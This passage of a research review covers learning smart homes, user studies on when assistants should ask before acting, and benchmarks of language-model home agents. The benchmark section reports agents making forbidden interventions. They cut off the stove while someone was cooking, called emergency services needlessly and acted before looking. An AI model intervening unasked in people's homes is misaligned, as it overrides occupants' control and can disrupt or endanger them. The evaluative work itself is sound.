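| 3 | chooses a higher intensity | turns it up, or leaves it | whether this level is acceptable |
| 4 | goes higher again if necessary | leaves it | this level costs only its electricity |

The system needed only three or four visits to learn how bright to set a light. Because it starts in the dark and raises the brightness, it finds the dimmest level the occupant will tolerate, which may be dimmer than the level they would have picked. This was deliberate, since saving energy was half the objective, but the result is a poor record of what the person likes.

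### Testing the occupant

In 5% of its decisions, ACHE deliberately chose a dimmer setting than the one it currently rated best. If the occupant did not complain, ACHE lowered its estimate of that setting's cost, and eventually the setting became the normal one. ACHE experimented only with settings that would save energy, whereas standard Q-learning tries random actions, which could turn bedroom lights to full brightness at midnight.

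An invented example shows how slow this could be. Suppose α is one half, the dimmer setting saves 0.03 cents a visit, and an earlier complaint has left its estimated cost one cent too high. Each test without a complaint halves the excess, so the dimmer setting becomes preferred after six tests. If one visit in twenty is a test, that takes about 120 visits. Undoing a single new complaint would then take another five tests without one.

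One complaint therefore counts for more than several occasions without one, which is sensible because silence proves little. Over a long stay, though, this protects occupants only if they keep complaining. The tests continue indefinitely, always in the same direction, and a person may tire of correcting a hall light or get used to the gloom. The occupant of the Adaptive House had designed its test, but Nest Labs' customers disliked a similar experiment with their heating.

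The savings were also tiny. Dimming a 100-watt lamp to 80 watts for an hour saves 0.14 cents. At the house's prices, that is worth doing only if the chance of an override is below about 14%, ignoring anything ACHE might learn from the attempt.

### Predicting the next room

The lighting system responded slowly, and a light is little use if it comes on after someone has crossed a dark room. ACHE therefore used a neural network to predict when people would enter a zone. Four times a second, the network estimated the probability that each of eight zones would become occupied within the next two seconds. Its 107 inputs came from motion sensors, doors, sound levels, the rooms already in use and the time of day.

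When the network failed to predict that someone would enter a room, the eight sensor snapshots from the preceding two seconds became training examples of a person approaching. The team retrained the network whenever 200 new examples had accumulated.

Its predictions were nevertheless weak, because two seconds of motion and sound reveal little about whether a person in a hallway will turn into the kitchen or walk past it. In a later run, the designers cut the penalty for a miss to a tenth of a cent, the same as for a false alarm. With equal penalties, and ignoring electricity, ACHE should switch on a light whenever an entry is more likely than not. Frequent errors were acceptable with penalties this low, because they usually meant only that a lamp briefly lit an empty room.

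### The evidence from the Adaptive House

Mozer and Debra Miller's first lighting results cover 24 nights, with events recorded only between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. Around event 1,700, they found a programming error that had assigned some costs to the wrong decisions. They corrected it and continued training, and the costs then settled at a low level. The learning curve therefore partly reflects the correction, and the period after it was short.

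The later run lasted about three months and covered more than 8,000 events during the same hours. Mozer and colleagues concluded that even the prototype was "on balance a win". They also considered living with it essential to the evaluation, because it forced them to deal with problems a demonstration could avoid, such as how the system should behave before it has learned anything.

Both sets of lighting results track ACHE's own costs over time, so they do not show how much better it was than ordinary switches or a few fixed rules. In *The Adaptive House*, a set of lecture slides, Mozer, Dodier and colleagues themselves ask whether a simple rule-based system would "do 99% of the job".

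The heating research made such a comparison. *The Neurothermostat* (Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier, 1997) describes a house with over 75 sensors and a controller for its furnace. Every ten minutes, the controller considers possible sequences of furnace decisions for the next two hours, picks the cheapest and carries out its first step.

To compare the cost of gas with that of discomfort, they imagined a person working for 24 hours in a home 5 °C colder than the person wanted, and valued each lost hour of work at a salary of $28 an hour. They assumed that discomfort grew with the square of the temperature gap, after an allowance of 1 °C. An hour at 3 °C below the preferred temperature would then cost about 19 cents if the person lost one hour of work during the cold day, or 56 cents if the person lost three. Running the furnace for an hour cost 71 cents.

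The team then tested the controller against three simpler policies, using eight months of records of when the house's single resident was at home:

| Heating policy | Daily cost if one hour is lost | Daily cost if three hours are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Neurothermostat | $6.77 | $7.05 |
| Constant 22.5 °C | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| 22.5 °C when occupied, 18 °C when empty | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| Timer based on average departure and return times | $8.12 | $9.74 |

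The timer did worst, which supports Mozer's argument that even people who say their lives are too irregular to predict have patterns they overlook. For instance, somebody who is out at three in the morning will probably still be out at four.

But only the occupant's comings and goings were real. The rest was a simulation in which it was always 0 °C outside, the preferred temperature never changed, and the occupant's discomfort followed the formula exactly. Nobody could override the heating. The comparison is good evidence that software can predict when a person will be home, but it doesn't show that software can infer what temperature they want.

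Mozer later remarked that he had regularised his own schedule to suit the house, and the talk slides list "mutual adaptation" among the project's lessons. A controller that predicts when someone will come home scores better if that person starts keeping regular hours, so an improving score could mean that either the controller or the person has changed. Mozer could notice the change because he knew what ACHE was predicting, but an ordinary occupant might adjust without realising it.

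### Rules written by a student room

The iDorm contained a bed, a desk, a wardrobe and a computer, with sensors and wiring hidden in the walls and ceiling. *Creating an Ambient-Intelligence Environment Using Embedded Agents* (Hagras, Callaghan and colleagues, 2004) reports on a man who lived there for five and a half days. A software agent controlled a heater, a cooling fan, the blinds and six lamps. Its 11 inputs covered the time, light and temperature, whether he was on the bed or in the desk chair, whether the window was open, and whether he was working, listening to something or watching a video.

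The occupant used a handheld computer to change anything he disliked. The researchers' principle was that "the user is king", so the agent carried out every instruction immediately unless it was unsafe. The agent also learned from these instructions.

For each change the agent recorded the state of the room and the new setting, and turned the pair into a rule, such as "if it is evening and he is on the bed, the bedside lamp is bright". The rules used fuzzy logic, in which categories overlap. A room at 20 °C might be "warm" to a degree of 0.6 and "cool" to a degree of 0.4. Multiplying the degrees for all of a rule's conditions gives the rule's strength at that moment, and when several rules apply, the agent averages what they prescribe:

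setting = sum of (strength × prescribed setting) / sum of strengths

If one rule with strength 0.6 prescribes a lamp at 80% and another with strength 0.2 prescribes 40%, the agent sets the lamp to 70%. If the occupant then turns it down to 30%, the agent changes every rule with a strength above zero to prescribe the category that best fits 30%, perhaps "dim".

The override replaces both rules completely, even though the second barely applied. One override can therefore change how the lamp behaves in similar situations that the occupant wasn't thinking about. This speeds up learning, since he doesn't have to correct each variation separately, but it also means that a single exception, such as turning the lamp down because of a headache, would alter several rules.

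In another Essex paper, *An Intelligent Fuzzy Agent Approach for Realising Ambient Intelligence*, Doctor, Hagras and Callaghan (2005) propose a remedy called "learning inertia". The agent would wait until the occupant had made the same change several times before revising a rule. The earlier Nest thermostats used a mild form of this idea by requiring two similar changes. The drawback is that an occupant whose taste has really changed has to repeat the correction.

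### A flashing lamp at three in the morning

The best account of living there is the diary of Anthony Pounds-Cornish, who stayed for 50 hours in an earlier trial and also co-wrote the 2004 paper. The university's magazine, *Wyvern*, published the diary as *Sleeping with Agents* (2002).

On the first evening he lowered the blinds because the sun was reflecting off his monitor, and went to dinner. When he came back and sat down, the agent switched on the table lamp and opened the blinds. He noticed that they were not in the position he had chosen, then realised that the sun no longer reached the screen. An occupant who reacted faster might have closed them again, and the agent would have learned the wrong preference.

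During the night the agent learned to switch the bed lamp off when he was in bed and on when he got up. At three in the morning the lamp began flashing. He got up and found a loose wire on the pressure pad under the bed, which made it appear that he was repeatedly getting in and out. He overrode the agent to keep the lamp off and fixed the wire before breakfast.

The agent had inferred his wish correctly but acted on a false reading. He overrode it because of the fault, but the override looked like a judgement about the lamp. Under the procedure the group published in 2004, such an override would have rewritten every active lamp rule, including the correct one. Finding the cause also required knowing about the pressure pad, and a lodger who didn't know about it would probably have unplugged the lamp.

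By the second afternoon, Pounds-Cornish was making far fewer changes than on the day before. Wyvern explains that the experimenters counted this as success because they took fewer corrections to mean more correct decisions. Pounds-Cornish, who had helped build the room, knew this during or soon after his stay.

### Counting rules and corrections

The longer stays used the same kind of measure:

| Stay | When the agent acted | Sign of success |
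|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | while learning | far fewer changes by the second afternoon |
| 132 hours | while learning, after a short period of watching | no new rules after hour 72 |
| Five days | on the last two days, after three days of watching | corrections levelled off by early afternoon on the second of those days |

In the 132-hour stay, the agent started with no rules, learned 128 in the first nine hours, and had 280 by the end. Learning slowed sharply after the first day but jumped between hours 60 and 72, which Hagras and colleagues attributed to the occupant taking up a new activity. The agent added no rules in the remaining two and a half days, and they concluded that he was generally satisfied.

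The researchers had some evidence beyond the occupant's silence. They compared the agent's rules with a journal of his decisions to check that it had learned what he intended. This is a better test than counting overrides because it can reveal a rule that fits his actions but misses his purpose. It is less informative about irritations he never acted on, since the journal was a record of his decisions.

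A new activity caused the jump in corrections at hour 60, on the third day, so the few corrections afterward may mean only that he did nothing else new. A cold snap, an exam week or a friend staying over would have been a harder test, but five and a half days left little time for any of them.

The result was more convincing as engineering, because Hagras and colleagues had not known whether a usable set of rules would fit on the agent's small processor. The inputs and outputs allowed 62,208 possible rules, and the processor could store 450 without slowing down. This occupant needed only 280.

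For the first three days of the five-day stay, the agent only recorded what the occupant did, collecting 408 snapshots from which it derived 186 rules. It then took control for two days and added 120 more. Some of these were corrections, but according to Doctor and colleagues, the agent also wrote a rule whenever it met a situation that no existing rule covered, using whatever settings the devices had at that moment. If the occupant was reading by a lamp that he had not bothered to adjust, the agent could record the lamp's current level as his preference, and a later override might have to remove that rule.

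The flattening of the corrections is also weak evidence on its own, because only an afternoon and evening remained to see whether it would last.

### One occupant and cheap mistakes

These experiments showed that software can learn quickly from overrides in an occupied building, using modest hardware. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would suit other people. Each stay involved only one occupant, so every override came from the person whose preferences the software was learning. In the Adaptive House that person was the inventor, and in the first iDorm trial he was a member of the team. Such occupants know what the system is trying to do, can diagnose faults such as a loose wire, and have reasons to be patient with it. They may also correct it more conscientiously than an ordinary occupant would, which would make the learning seem faster than it would be in other homes.

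The projects mostly dealt with minor mistakes that were easy to reverse. If a lamp is too dim, the occupant notices at once and corrects it with one movement. ACHE could learn how to set a light by getting it wrong two or three times, and keep testing the occupant afterwards, only because each error cost about a cent.

Mozer left music and television to manual control, and ACHE's accounting helps explain why. A person's choice of music depends heavily on mood, which motion sensors and thermometers do not measure, so wrong guesses would be common. The wrong music would also be more annoying than a dim lamp, while a correct guess would save only the small effort of choosing, which many people enjoy. Heating is a better candidate for automation because it has to start before anyone arrives, and few people want to plan it. The Essex researchers were bolder and let their agent operate a media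 player and a word processor, as well as the lamps, during the five-day stay.

Later live-in experiments have clearly changed the buildings and algorithms, but have less clearly enlarged the group of occupants. Both Essex papers left experiments with several users to future work. The group also turned to how much autonomy people should be able to choose, a question raised in *Inhabited intelligent environments*. *Managing Adaptive Versatile Environments*, by Youngblood, Cook and Holder, presents MavHome, a Texas project that again assumed a single inhabitant and measured success by how much less that person interacted with the devices. *LightLearn*, by Park, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), applied reinforcement learning to lighting in several rooms, but these were the researchers' own offices.

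*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) compared two ways of controlling heating and cooling in a real home. Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, used 22% less energy than the existing controller. Predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the building much as the Neurothermostat did, saved 20% but caused slightly less discomfort, and it performed better overall when the comparison accounted for comfort. One of the main difficulties was starting the learning controller safely, before it had any experience of the house. Mozer's team had faced the same problem in the Adaptive House, where the occupant affected by the early mistakes could also fix them.

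## Laboratory studies of asking, notifying and acting silently

Some of the people who tested the Adaptive House and the iDorm had helped to build them, and they experienced only the mistakes their systems happened to make. In a laboratory, researchers can recruit people who had no part in building the system. They can also stage mistakes, such as turning on the television when somebody wanted the light, and ask participants about them immediately. But the participants never have to live with the system.

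### Twelve scenes in a mock living room

In *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants*, Chiang, Chou and colleagues (2020) staged such mistakes for 20 people in Taiwan, aged 20 to 33. Their laboratory was furnished like a living room and had a camera on the ceiling. They asked each participant to imagine an assistant that used the camera to predict which appliance they wanted and then switched that appliance on. A hidden operator did the switching, a technique known as the Wizard of Oz method.

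Each participant acted out 12 short scenes. A moderator supplied the situation and the wish, such as waking up and wanting the light on. While the participant acted and thought aloud, the operator turned an appliance on early, turned it on late, or acted on a false prediction, for example by starting the television when the participant wanted the air conditioning. A notice came before the action, after it or not at all. The scenes covered all nine combinations and repeated three of them:

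| Action | Notice before | Notice after | No notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 2 scenes | 2 scenes | 1 scene |
| Early | 1 scene | 1 scene | 1 scene |
| Late | 1 scene | 1 scene | 2 scenes |

Some notices asked for permission and others only reported the action. They also stated a confidence level, as in "I have 20% confidence that you want to turn on the AC". The researchers randomly assigned either a low level (20%) or a high one (80%), so guesses with a high figure were no more likely to be correct, and participants could not learn how far to trust it. People might react differently to a figure that had proved reliable.

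### When people wanted to be asked

Participants generally wanted the assistant to ask or notify them. One heard a beep but did not realise the air conditioner had come on, and others found silent actions frightening. Most said the assistant should act without asking when its confidence was high and ask when its confidence was low. They also preferred to be asked while it was still learning a habit.

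This resembles the thresholds for acting, asking and refraining in the theory above, except at the bottom of the scale. At 20%, the assistant should ask only if a question is less than a fifth as bad for the user as a miss, and otherwise do nothing. A question may well bother people that little when they are being paid to sit in a laboratory and discuss the assistant.

Participants also considered how serious or inconvenient an error would be. One wanted the assistant to ask before turning on gas or anything else dangerous, but did not mind a harmless mistake if the switch was on the way. Another objected to having to get up to switch off the wrong device. Advance warning could also help people coordinate with the system, for example by closing the window before the air conditioning started. One man wanted the assistant to ask whenever children were in the room, because a television that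 came on by itself might draw them away from their books.

A few participants disliked automatic action no matter how accurate the system's guess was. One called it disrespectful for the system to turn on the television without asking. A system that stops asking as it becomes more accurate will therefore suit some occupants but offend others.

### Confident mistakes and reasonable ones

False or late actions annoyed participants most when the assistant had taken them with high confidence. They found an error understandable if the notice had given a low confidence figure, but a high figure meant that both the guess and the estimate of its reliability were wrong. By the participants' own rule, the assistant should also take high-confidence actions without asking, so nobody would have had a chance to stop these errors. One participant wanted to know which movements had misled the assistant so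 that they could "weaken the connection".

When the assistant acted correctly but reported only 20% confidence, some participants put the result down to luck, and one still counted it as a wrong prediction. Another wondered whether 20% confidence in one option meant 80% in the other. Nine people preferred confidence shown as numbers, seven preferred words such as "high", two liked both equally and two had no opinion. Some saw no use for the figure once the assistant had acted. For them, a way to undo the action would be more useful in a notice that arrives afterwards.

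Chiang and colleagues doubt that confidence is the best thing to report, but they did not test an alternative, such as naming the behaviour that prompted the action.

Participants often excused a false action if it made sense to them. One person thought it reasonable for the assistant to confuse two remote controls that lay side by side. Another, who wanted the air conditioning and got the television, said he might have turned on the television next anyway.

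This tolerance makes the system easier to live with, but it also makes training harder. If someone leaves the television on because the mistake was understandable, software that treats a lack of correction as satisfaction will record a success. Chiang and colleagues warn that these uncorrected errors could distort the assistant's later confidence estimates.

### Four ways to improve the assistant

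Participants described four strategies for improving the predictions. Some wanted to change the settings by adjusting the distance or number of seconds that triggered an action, or by marking a spot on a map of the home. Several also wanted to raise the confidence figure by hand, although the assistant was supposed to calculate it and changing it would not make the prediction more accurate.

Others would teach the assistant by repeating the same gesture and giving the same feedback each time. This is slow, but it gives a learning system the evidence it needs.

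A third group would simplify the room. One participant suggested moving the air conditioner's remote control away from the television's, so that reaching for one looked different from reaching for the other. Chiang and colleagues thought this reflected a more advanced understanding of the system. It addresses a real difficulty, but it requires the occupant to arrange the room to suit a camera.

The last strategy was to comply with what the assistant had already learned. Participants tried to remember which posture had triggered the right action and repeated it deliberately. They waved at the air conditioner, or stared at the light switch in the hope of raising the assistant's confidence. If this works, the predictions will become more accurate, but only because the person now uses a habit as a command. Guests won't know the command, and the occupant may forget how it started. Mozer had similarly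 kept more regular hours to suit the Adaptive House.

Some participants would do nothing, because they thought errors were the engineers' responsibility, and others would call customer service. Many who were willing to help did not want to do it immediately. One, imagining the end of a working day, preferred to give all the feedback later in one go. The study did not test whether any of these strategies worked, since the assistant was a person following a script.

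Eleven participants said how quickly such a system should learn their habits. Nine expected it to do so within a week, including two who said three days, and the other two would give it at least a month. Participants reasoned that their routines repeated weekly, but a week of observation provides only one example of each day.

### How many repetitions make a rule

The time a system needs depends partly on how much evidence its designer requires. In the adjustable-autonomy system that Ball and Callaghan built for the Essex iSpace, when somebody does something that no active rule covers, the software writes a new rule, such as "if the user is in the living room, turn on the television". Each new rule has a confidence between 0 and 1, and the system can act on it only when that confidence is above a certain threshold.

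Ball and Callaghan illustrate this with a starting confidence of 0.1, an increase of 0.1 for each repetition and a threshold of 0.9. After n occurrences:

confidence = 0.1 × n

At the highest autonomy level, the rule therefore starts to act after the ninth occurrence, which is the eighth repetition. At the second-highest level, the software can raise the rule's confidence only to 0.75. Confidence is 0.7 after seven occurrences and reaches the cap at the eighth. The software must then ask the occupant, whose approval adds the remaining 0.15. An occupant who answers promptly gets the rule one occurrence sooner than at the highest level.

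A daily habit takes nine days to occur nine times, slightly longer than most of Chiang's participants would allow, and a Sunday habit takes nine weeks. Learning either habit would take longer than that, because confidence also fades with time so that the software can discard rules nobody needs. Suppose it fades by 0.01 a day, an invented figure. A daily habit would then need ten occurrences, and a Sunday habit, gaining only 0.03 a week, would need 28. At 0.02 a day, the software would delete the Sunday rule before the next Sunday.

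The system's confidence in a rule is a count of repetitions, not a probability. A guest who turned on the television on eight evenings would bring a rule to the cap, just as the owner would. At the second-highest level, though, the system would then ask the owner, who could reject the rule. The question also covers every future use of the rule, whereas Chiang's assistant asked about single actions. For a lamp that comes on every evening, one question could replace 365 a year.

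Users may stop wanting a rule they once approved. Confidence in an active rule rises each time the rule changes the room, so it can stay in force merely because nobody challenges it. Rules that users write themselves start with a confidence of 1 that never decays, which keeps their instructions in force but also keeps any rules they have forgotten.

### Lamps, curtains and television

While the system was still under construction, Ball and Callaghan (2011), in *Perceptions of Autonomy*, surveyed 159 people online. A short animated film explained the four levels. When asked how useful each one was, over 80% of respondents gave a favourable rating to writing all the rules themselves, compared with about 60% for full autonomy. Their answers changed when the questions turned to particular parts of the home. These are the percentages of the 152 people who answered:

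| Part of the home | User writes rules alone | User writes, software suggests | Software writes, user approves | Software acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 13 | 29 | 36 | 20 |
| Heating | 13 | 30 | 39 | 16 |
| Entertainment | 28 | 37 | 25 | 11 |
| Security | 13 | 29 | 33 | 24 |
| Energy and similar services | 3 | 28 | 39 | 28 |

Approving rules written by the software was the most popular choice for everything except entertainment. Ball and Callaghan saw the reversal as a sign that opinions about such technology are unstable. Another explanation is that people can value being able to write rules without wanting to write the ones for the heating. The respondents were also unusually well prepared to write rules, since 56% had at least some programming experience.

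In the later trial, 20 people aged 20 to 45 used a tablet in the iSpace to create rules in three short tasks. Most had never programmed, and three-quarters had never heard of a smart home. They could choose how much to leave to the software, and they explained their choices in an interview afterwards.

They too liked to approve rules first. Ball and Callaghan report that worries about losing control were much weaker at the second-highest level than at the highest, because the software "put it in writing first". However, some people expected to tire of dealing with suggestions, just as others expected to tire of correcting a fully autonomous system.

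Many participants were happy to let the software control lights and air conditioning, since they considered their use of these routine and mistakes fairly harmless. They were more cautious about media and curtains. Choices of media depend on mood, so participants doubted that the software could predict them. Curtain use may be easier to predict, but participants feared that the curtains would open at an inappropriate moment, and closing them again doesn't undo the loss of privacy. Better prediction might therefore justify giving a system more autonomy over music, but not over curtains.

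### Training a home that did not learn

An occupant could also teach the system deliberately before it starts to act. Sieger, Hermann and colleagues (2022) studied how people felt about this in *User Involvement in Training Smart Home Agents*. In an online study, 303 participants watched animated films of two methods. In the first, the resident announced each activity, such as watching television. In the second, the resident told the home whether its action was right or wrong.

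Participants rated correction as slightly more controllable than announcing activities (3.86 versus 3.66 on a five-point scale). This surprised the researchers, who had expected people to see more clearly how a home would use the announcements. The result mildly favours learning from overrides, although participants all saw the correction film second and had not tried either method.

In the laboratory, 30 people each spent 60 to 90 minutes in a furnished one-room flat. They chose three activities, such as reading or making tea, and tapped an app at the start and end of each. The experimenter then asked them to repeat an activity, and the lights came on. Afterwards, their average rating of how well they understood AI had risen from 4.33 to 5.20 out of seven, and of how controllable it was from 4.67 to 5.33.

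The flat had not actually learned anything. The motion sensors were fake, and the experimenter had switched on the lights. People felt that AI was more controllable afterwards, even though they had not controlled any AI. Sieger and colleagues acknowledge that a company could exploit this effect to win trust for a questionable system. The study also had no comparison group, so the explanation and the demonstration may account for part of the increase. Several participants mentioned one or the other when they explained why they understood AI better.

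Their ratings of smart homes as controllable barely changed, from 5.57 to 5.60. Several participants asked how they would control the home once it had learned their activities, or how they would find out what it was doing, neither of which was explained in the training app.

These participants were often more patient than Chiang's. Many would spend little time training a home for comfort but more to save energy, and nearly all would spend much longer on a system to support an older relative. The one-week limit in the Taiwanese study may therefore apply mainly to conveniences such as the lamps and televisions in its scenes.

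### Obvious actions and predictable ones

Chiang's participants mostly accepted the assistant acting without asking when it was confident. In another Wizard of Oz experiment, people were more protective of the occupant's decision. Six participants each spent about two and a half hours in a studio flat while another participant watched through cameras and played the voice assistant. The hidden players could operate the lights, blinds, television and music silently, but they asked every time.

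All six occupants preferred the assistant to ask before acting, even when the right action seemed obvious. When one woman put on a film while music was playing, the assistant offered to turn the music off. She accepted and liked the offer, but said she would not have wanted the assistant to do it without asking, because she might occasionally want both. The people playing the assistant had been told to respect the occupants' control, so the study doesn't show whether they would have asked so constantly without that instruction. The assistant never acted silently, so the occupants' objections to silent action were hypothetical.

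Occupants readily declined offers they liked because they did not need them at that moment, and they wanted to hear the same offers again another day. A refusal can therefore be a one-time exception, and software that drops a suggestion after one "no" may stop offering something the occupant still wants.

*Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) repeated this experiment with language-model agents playing the human participants. The timing and style of the conversations broadly matched those in the original, though the simulated assistant asked more exploratory questions after an activity had ended. Simulations like this can help researchers rehearse a study, but they can't establish how annoyed a person would be.

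Recent work suggests that people care about how predictable a system is, as well as whether it asks. In *Choosing Together* (2026), six groups of older adults with cognitive impairment and their care partners chose features for a kitchen. Four groups picked a light that came on when a cupboard door opened. Two of them preferred it to a light that came on when someone approached, one because of a man's experience with an automatic bin that opened whenever he walked past. Both lights are automatic, but a person opening a door knows what will happen. *Choosing Together* concludes that acceptance depended on this predictability, although the groups were choosing designs and not using a working kitchen.

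Predictability may also explain why people can feel in control without giving commands. *Control Without Control* (2026) reports on two studies of assistive robots that responded to people's behaviour. In 11 of 15 relevant responses in one study and 13 of 15 in the other, participants described feeling in control when the robot seemed to respond to them. A rough sense of how the robot worked was often enough for them to feel this way, though some still wanted an explicit signal. People who imagined robotic rooms for *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026) often wanted one too, because they feared misinterpretation. They expected trust to grow gradually.

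### Fatigue, habit and family politics

Questions that people accept in a laboratory may annoy them at home. In the studio flat, the assistant started a conversation about 30 times per session, or once every five minutes, and nobody reported annoyance. At that rate, someone at home from six until eleven would face 60 interruptions an evening and 420 a week. The review *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (2026) notes that people may ignore or disable recommendations that come too often or do not seem relevant. If they do, a system that asks before acting will not get the answers it needs.

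Short sessions also leave no time for habits to form. Participants can't get used to a dim lamp, start ignoring notifications or forget how to set the heating by hand. Chiang's sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) takes participants through a simulated day with an office and travel assistant in about 15 minutes.

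In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) tested household robots with a simulated person who adapted to what the robot did. Methods that had looked good with an unchanging person did much worse, and some created more work than they saved. The experiment gives reason to doubt short or static tests, but it does not measure how real people adapt, because a language model generated the person's reactions.

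Laboratory studies also leave out most of the family. Every scene in Chiang's study had one participant, so the man who worried about distracting children had to imagine them. Participants in the iSpace said they would reduce the system's autonomy when visitors came, because their own rules might not suit guests and they didn't want the software to learn from the guests. One thought a learning home would be a good way to monitor how much television the children watched, but no children were present to give their view.

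## Tests of language-model agents that act unprompted

In several of the laboratory studies, a hidden person did the assistant's work. A language model can now do much of that work. It can read a description of a room, infer that somebody needs something and operate the devices. Researchers have tested such agents in a simulated house, on simulated phones and with recordings of people's daily lives. The agents often acted when they should have looked, asked or done nothing.

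### From a schedule to a description

A learning thermostat works from stored times and temperatures, while a language-model agent works from a text description, sometimes with camera images. Other software writes the description from sensor readings and stored history. The model infers what somebody may need and calls functions, which are commands a device accepts, such as setting a lamp to 40%.

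*ProAgent* follows these steps on augmented-reality glasses, which display information over the wearer's view. Sensors track movement, location and conversation all the time. The camera takes a picture every minute, or every five seconds if the wearer is moving or near a place such as a shop or station. The model receives the picture, some recent history and stored preferences such as "I am price-sensitive". It describes what the wearer seems to be doing, judges whether help is needed, and can then use any of 20 tools, such as a bus timetable. Irrelevant preferences made its judgements worse, so the system retrieves only those that fit the scene.

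The language model adds general knowledge of why people do things. An agent that can read "off sick" in a calendar could treat two days of extra heating as an exception, because it has learned from text that ill people often want warmth. This knowledge includes many of the assumptions about reasonable behaviour that Armstrong and Mindermann considered necessary for inferring wishes.

A language model's general knowledge does not include a particular household's reasons. The model can list likely explanations for a cold kitchen, but it needs the household's history or an answer from an occupant to identify the right one. A fluent explanation can also make a guess seem better supported than it is.

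Some language-model systems for the home don't try to infer what occupants want before they ask. IoTGPT, for instance, infers context only from people's instructions.

Device readings alone may also give models too little information. *HomeLoop* cites an earlier test, SmartBench, in which models labelled device logs as normal or anomalous. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flagged 78% of the normal logs as anomalous.

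### One alarm with four possible causes

Engineers at the University of Toronto designed *HomeLoop*, published in November 2026, so that the same alert could have different causes. The agent can control devices in a simulated single-storey house, look through cameras, move a wheeled robot, and message the occupants or emergency services. Six models attempted each of 20 tasks twice:

| Family | Tasks | What starts the task | Runs passed |
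|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 7 | a smoke or leak alarm | 40 of 84 |
| Requests | 6 | an occupant's message | 44 of 72 |
| Entry | 3 | a door alert, such as the doorbell | 18 of 36 |
| Wellbeing | 2 | a fall alert from a watch | 14 of 24 |
| Chores | 2 | a routine event, such as the dryer finishing | 2 of 24 |

The models passed 61% of the runs that began with a request and 44% of the runs that began without one, though the tasks also differed in other ways. The agents did worst on the chores, which come closest to ordinary ambient help. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra emptied the dryer, and no model closed up the house after the occupant left.

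The overall score averages the five families, so the two chores count as much as the seven hazards:

| Model | Overall score | Runs passed, of 40 | Runs with a forbidden action | Runs missing a required action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.9% | 24 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 51.4% | 22 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.2% | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.9% | 21 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39.0% | 18 | 11 | 0 |
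| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.0% | 11 | 12 | 2 |

The smoke alarm scenario shows how the forbidden actions happened. The alarm may go off because of an overheating pan, a fire, an occupant cooking or a faulty sensor. The agent should turn off the stove for an overheating pan or a fire, call emergency services only for a fire, and let an occupant who is cooking continue. Astra turned off the stove about half a second after the alarm, both when there was a fire and when somebody was cooking. It did not identify the cook until about 15 seconds later.

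The models had time to take a picture before intervening. The overheating pan takes 170 seconds after the alarm to catch fire, and the models that took a picture first typically acted after 17 to 25 seconds. These times exclude the model's computing time, because the simulation pauses while the model runs. Of the 40 commands that Astra, Gemini Robotics-ER 2 and Luna sent to shut off the stove or the water, 39 came before they had taken any picture.

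Across all six models, 42 of the 122 failed runs included a forbidden intervention, and 16 lacked a required one. The agents leaned towards acting, but part of this difference arose because the tasks offered more chances to overreact. Judging by the pass conditions, an agent could fail nine tasks with an unnecessary shut-off or emergency call, and five by not intervening. With 12 runs of each task, the agents overreacted in about 39% of the runs where they could, and failed to intervene in about 27% of the runs where they had to.

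The pass conditions also reflect the designers' idea of good behaviour. An interrupted meal and an ignored fire each count as one failure, although ignoring a fire could do far more harm. Some people might prefer an agent that turns off the stove before checking whether anything is wrong.

Gemma made no forbidden interventions in the main house, but this was hardly good judgement, since in all its tests there it called the emergency services just once out of the 20 times it should have, and it let the real leak run every time. The researchers also ran Gemma in ten other homes, on 174 combinations of home and task that a scripted program had solved. It passed 42%, compared with 60% for the same mix of tasks in the main house. It made forbidden interventions in 15 runs, and turned off the stove while somebody was cooking in seven of the eight homes where the researchers tested this. A household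 therefore can't assume that an agent that was cautious in one home will be cautious in theirs. The researchers did not run the other five models in the ten other homes.

Two smaller experiments, with one run per task, are relevant to how a household might set up such an agent. In the first, the researchers replaced the camera images with labels for objects, people and postures. Astra passed 9 tasks instead of 12, and called emergency services for somebody asleep in bed. This is a problem for anyone who would accept sensors but not pictures. In the second, Astra could see what each action cost, and passed 10 tasks instead of 12. In the dryer task, it left the laundry in the drum and chose to notify the occupant, which it described as "the best inexpensive option".

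### Learned routines on a phone

A habit gives an agent a much weaker reason to act than an alarm does. In *KnowU-Bench*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a simulated Android phone to test whether agents could act on habits. They invented a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother, and had a language model write a dated log of each person's behaviour. In 64 tasks, the agent received the log, the time, the place and the screen, but no instruction. It had to act, ask or stay silent, and the right choice depended on whose phone it was. If it asked, GPT-4o answered as the user.

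The overall scores below also cover 42 tasks with clear instructions and 86 with vague ones. All figures are percentages of tasks passed.

| Model | Overall | Unprompted, easy | Unprompted, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4 | 84.4 | 53.1 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 51.6 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.3 | 50.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 37.5 | 68.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
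| Qwen3-VL-32B | 29.2 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 27.1 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 26.0 | 34.4 | 31.3 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 26.0 | 17.9 | 22.2 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 22.4 | 28.1 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.9 | 46.9 | 21.9 |

A model can score well on the unprompted tasks partly by taking no action on the phone. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had the second-best score on the easy tasks, even though it acted in only 32% of the cases that called for action. Qwen3.5-9B had the best score on the hard tasks but came last in the simulated house.

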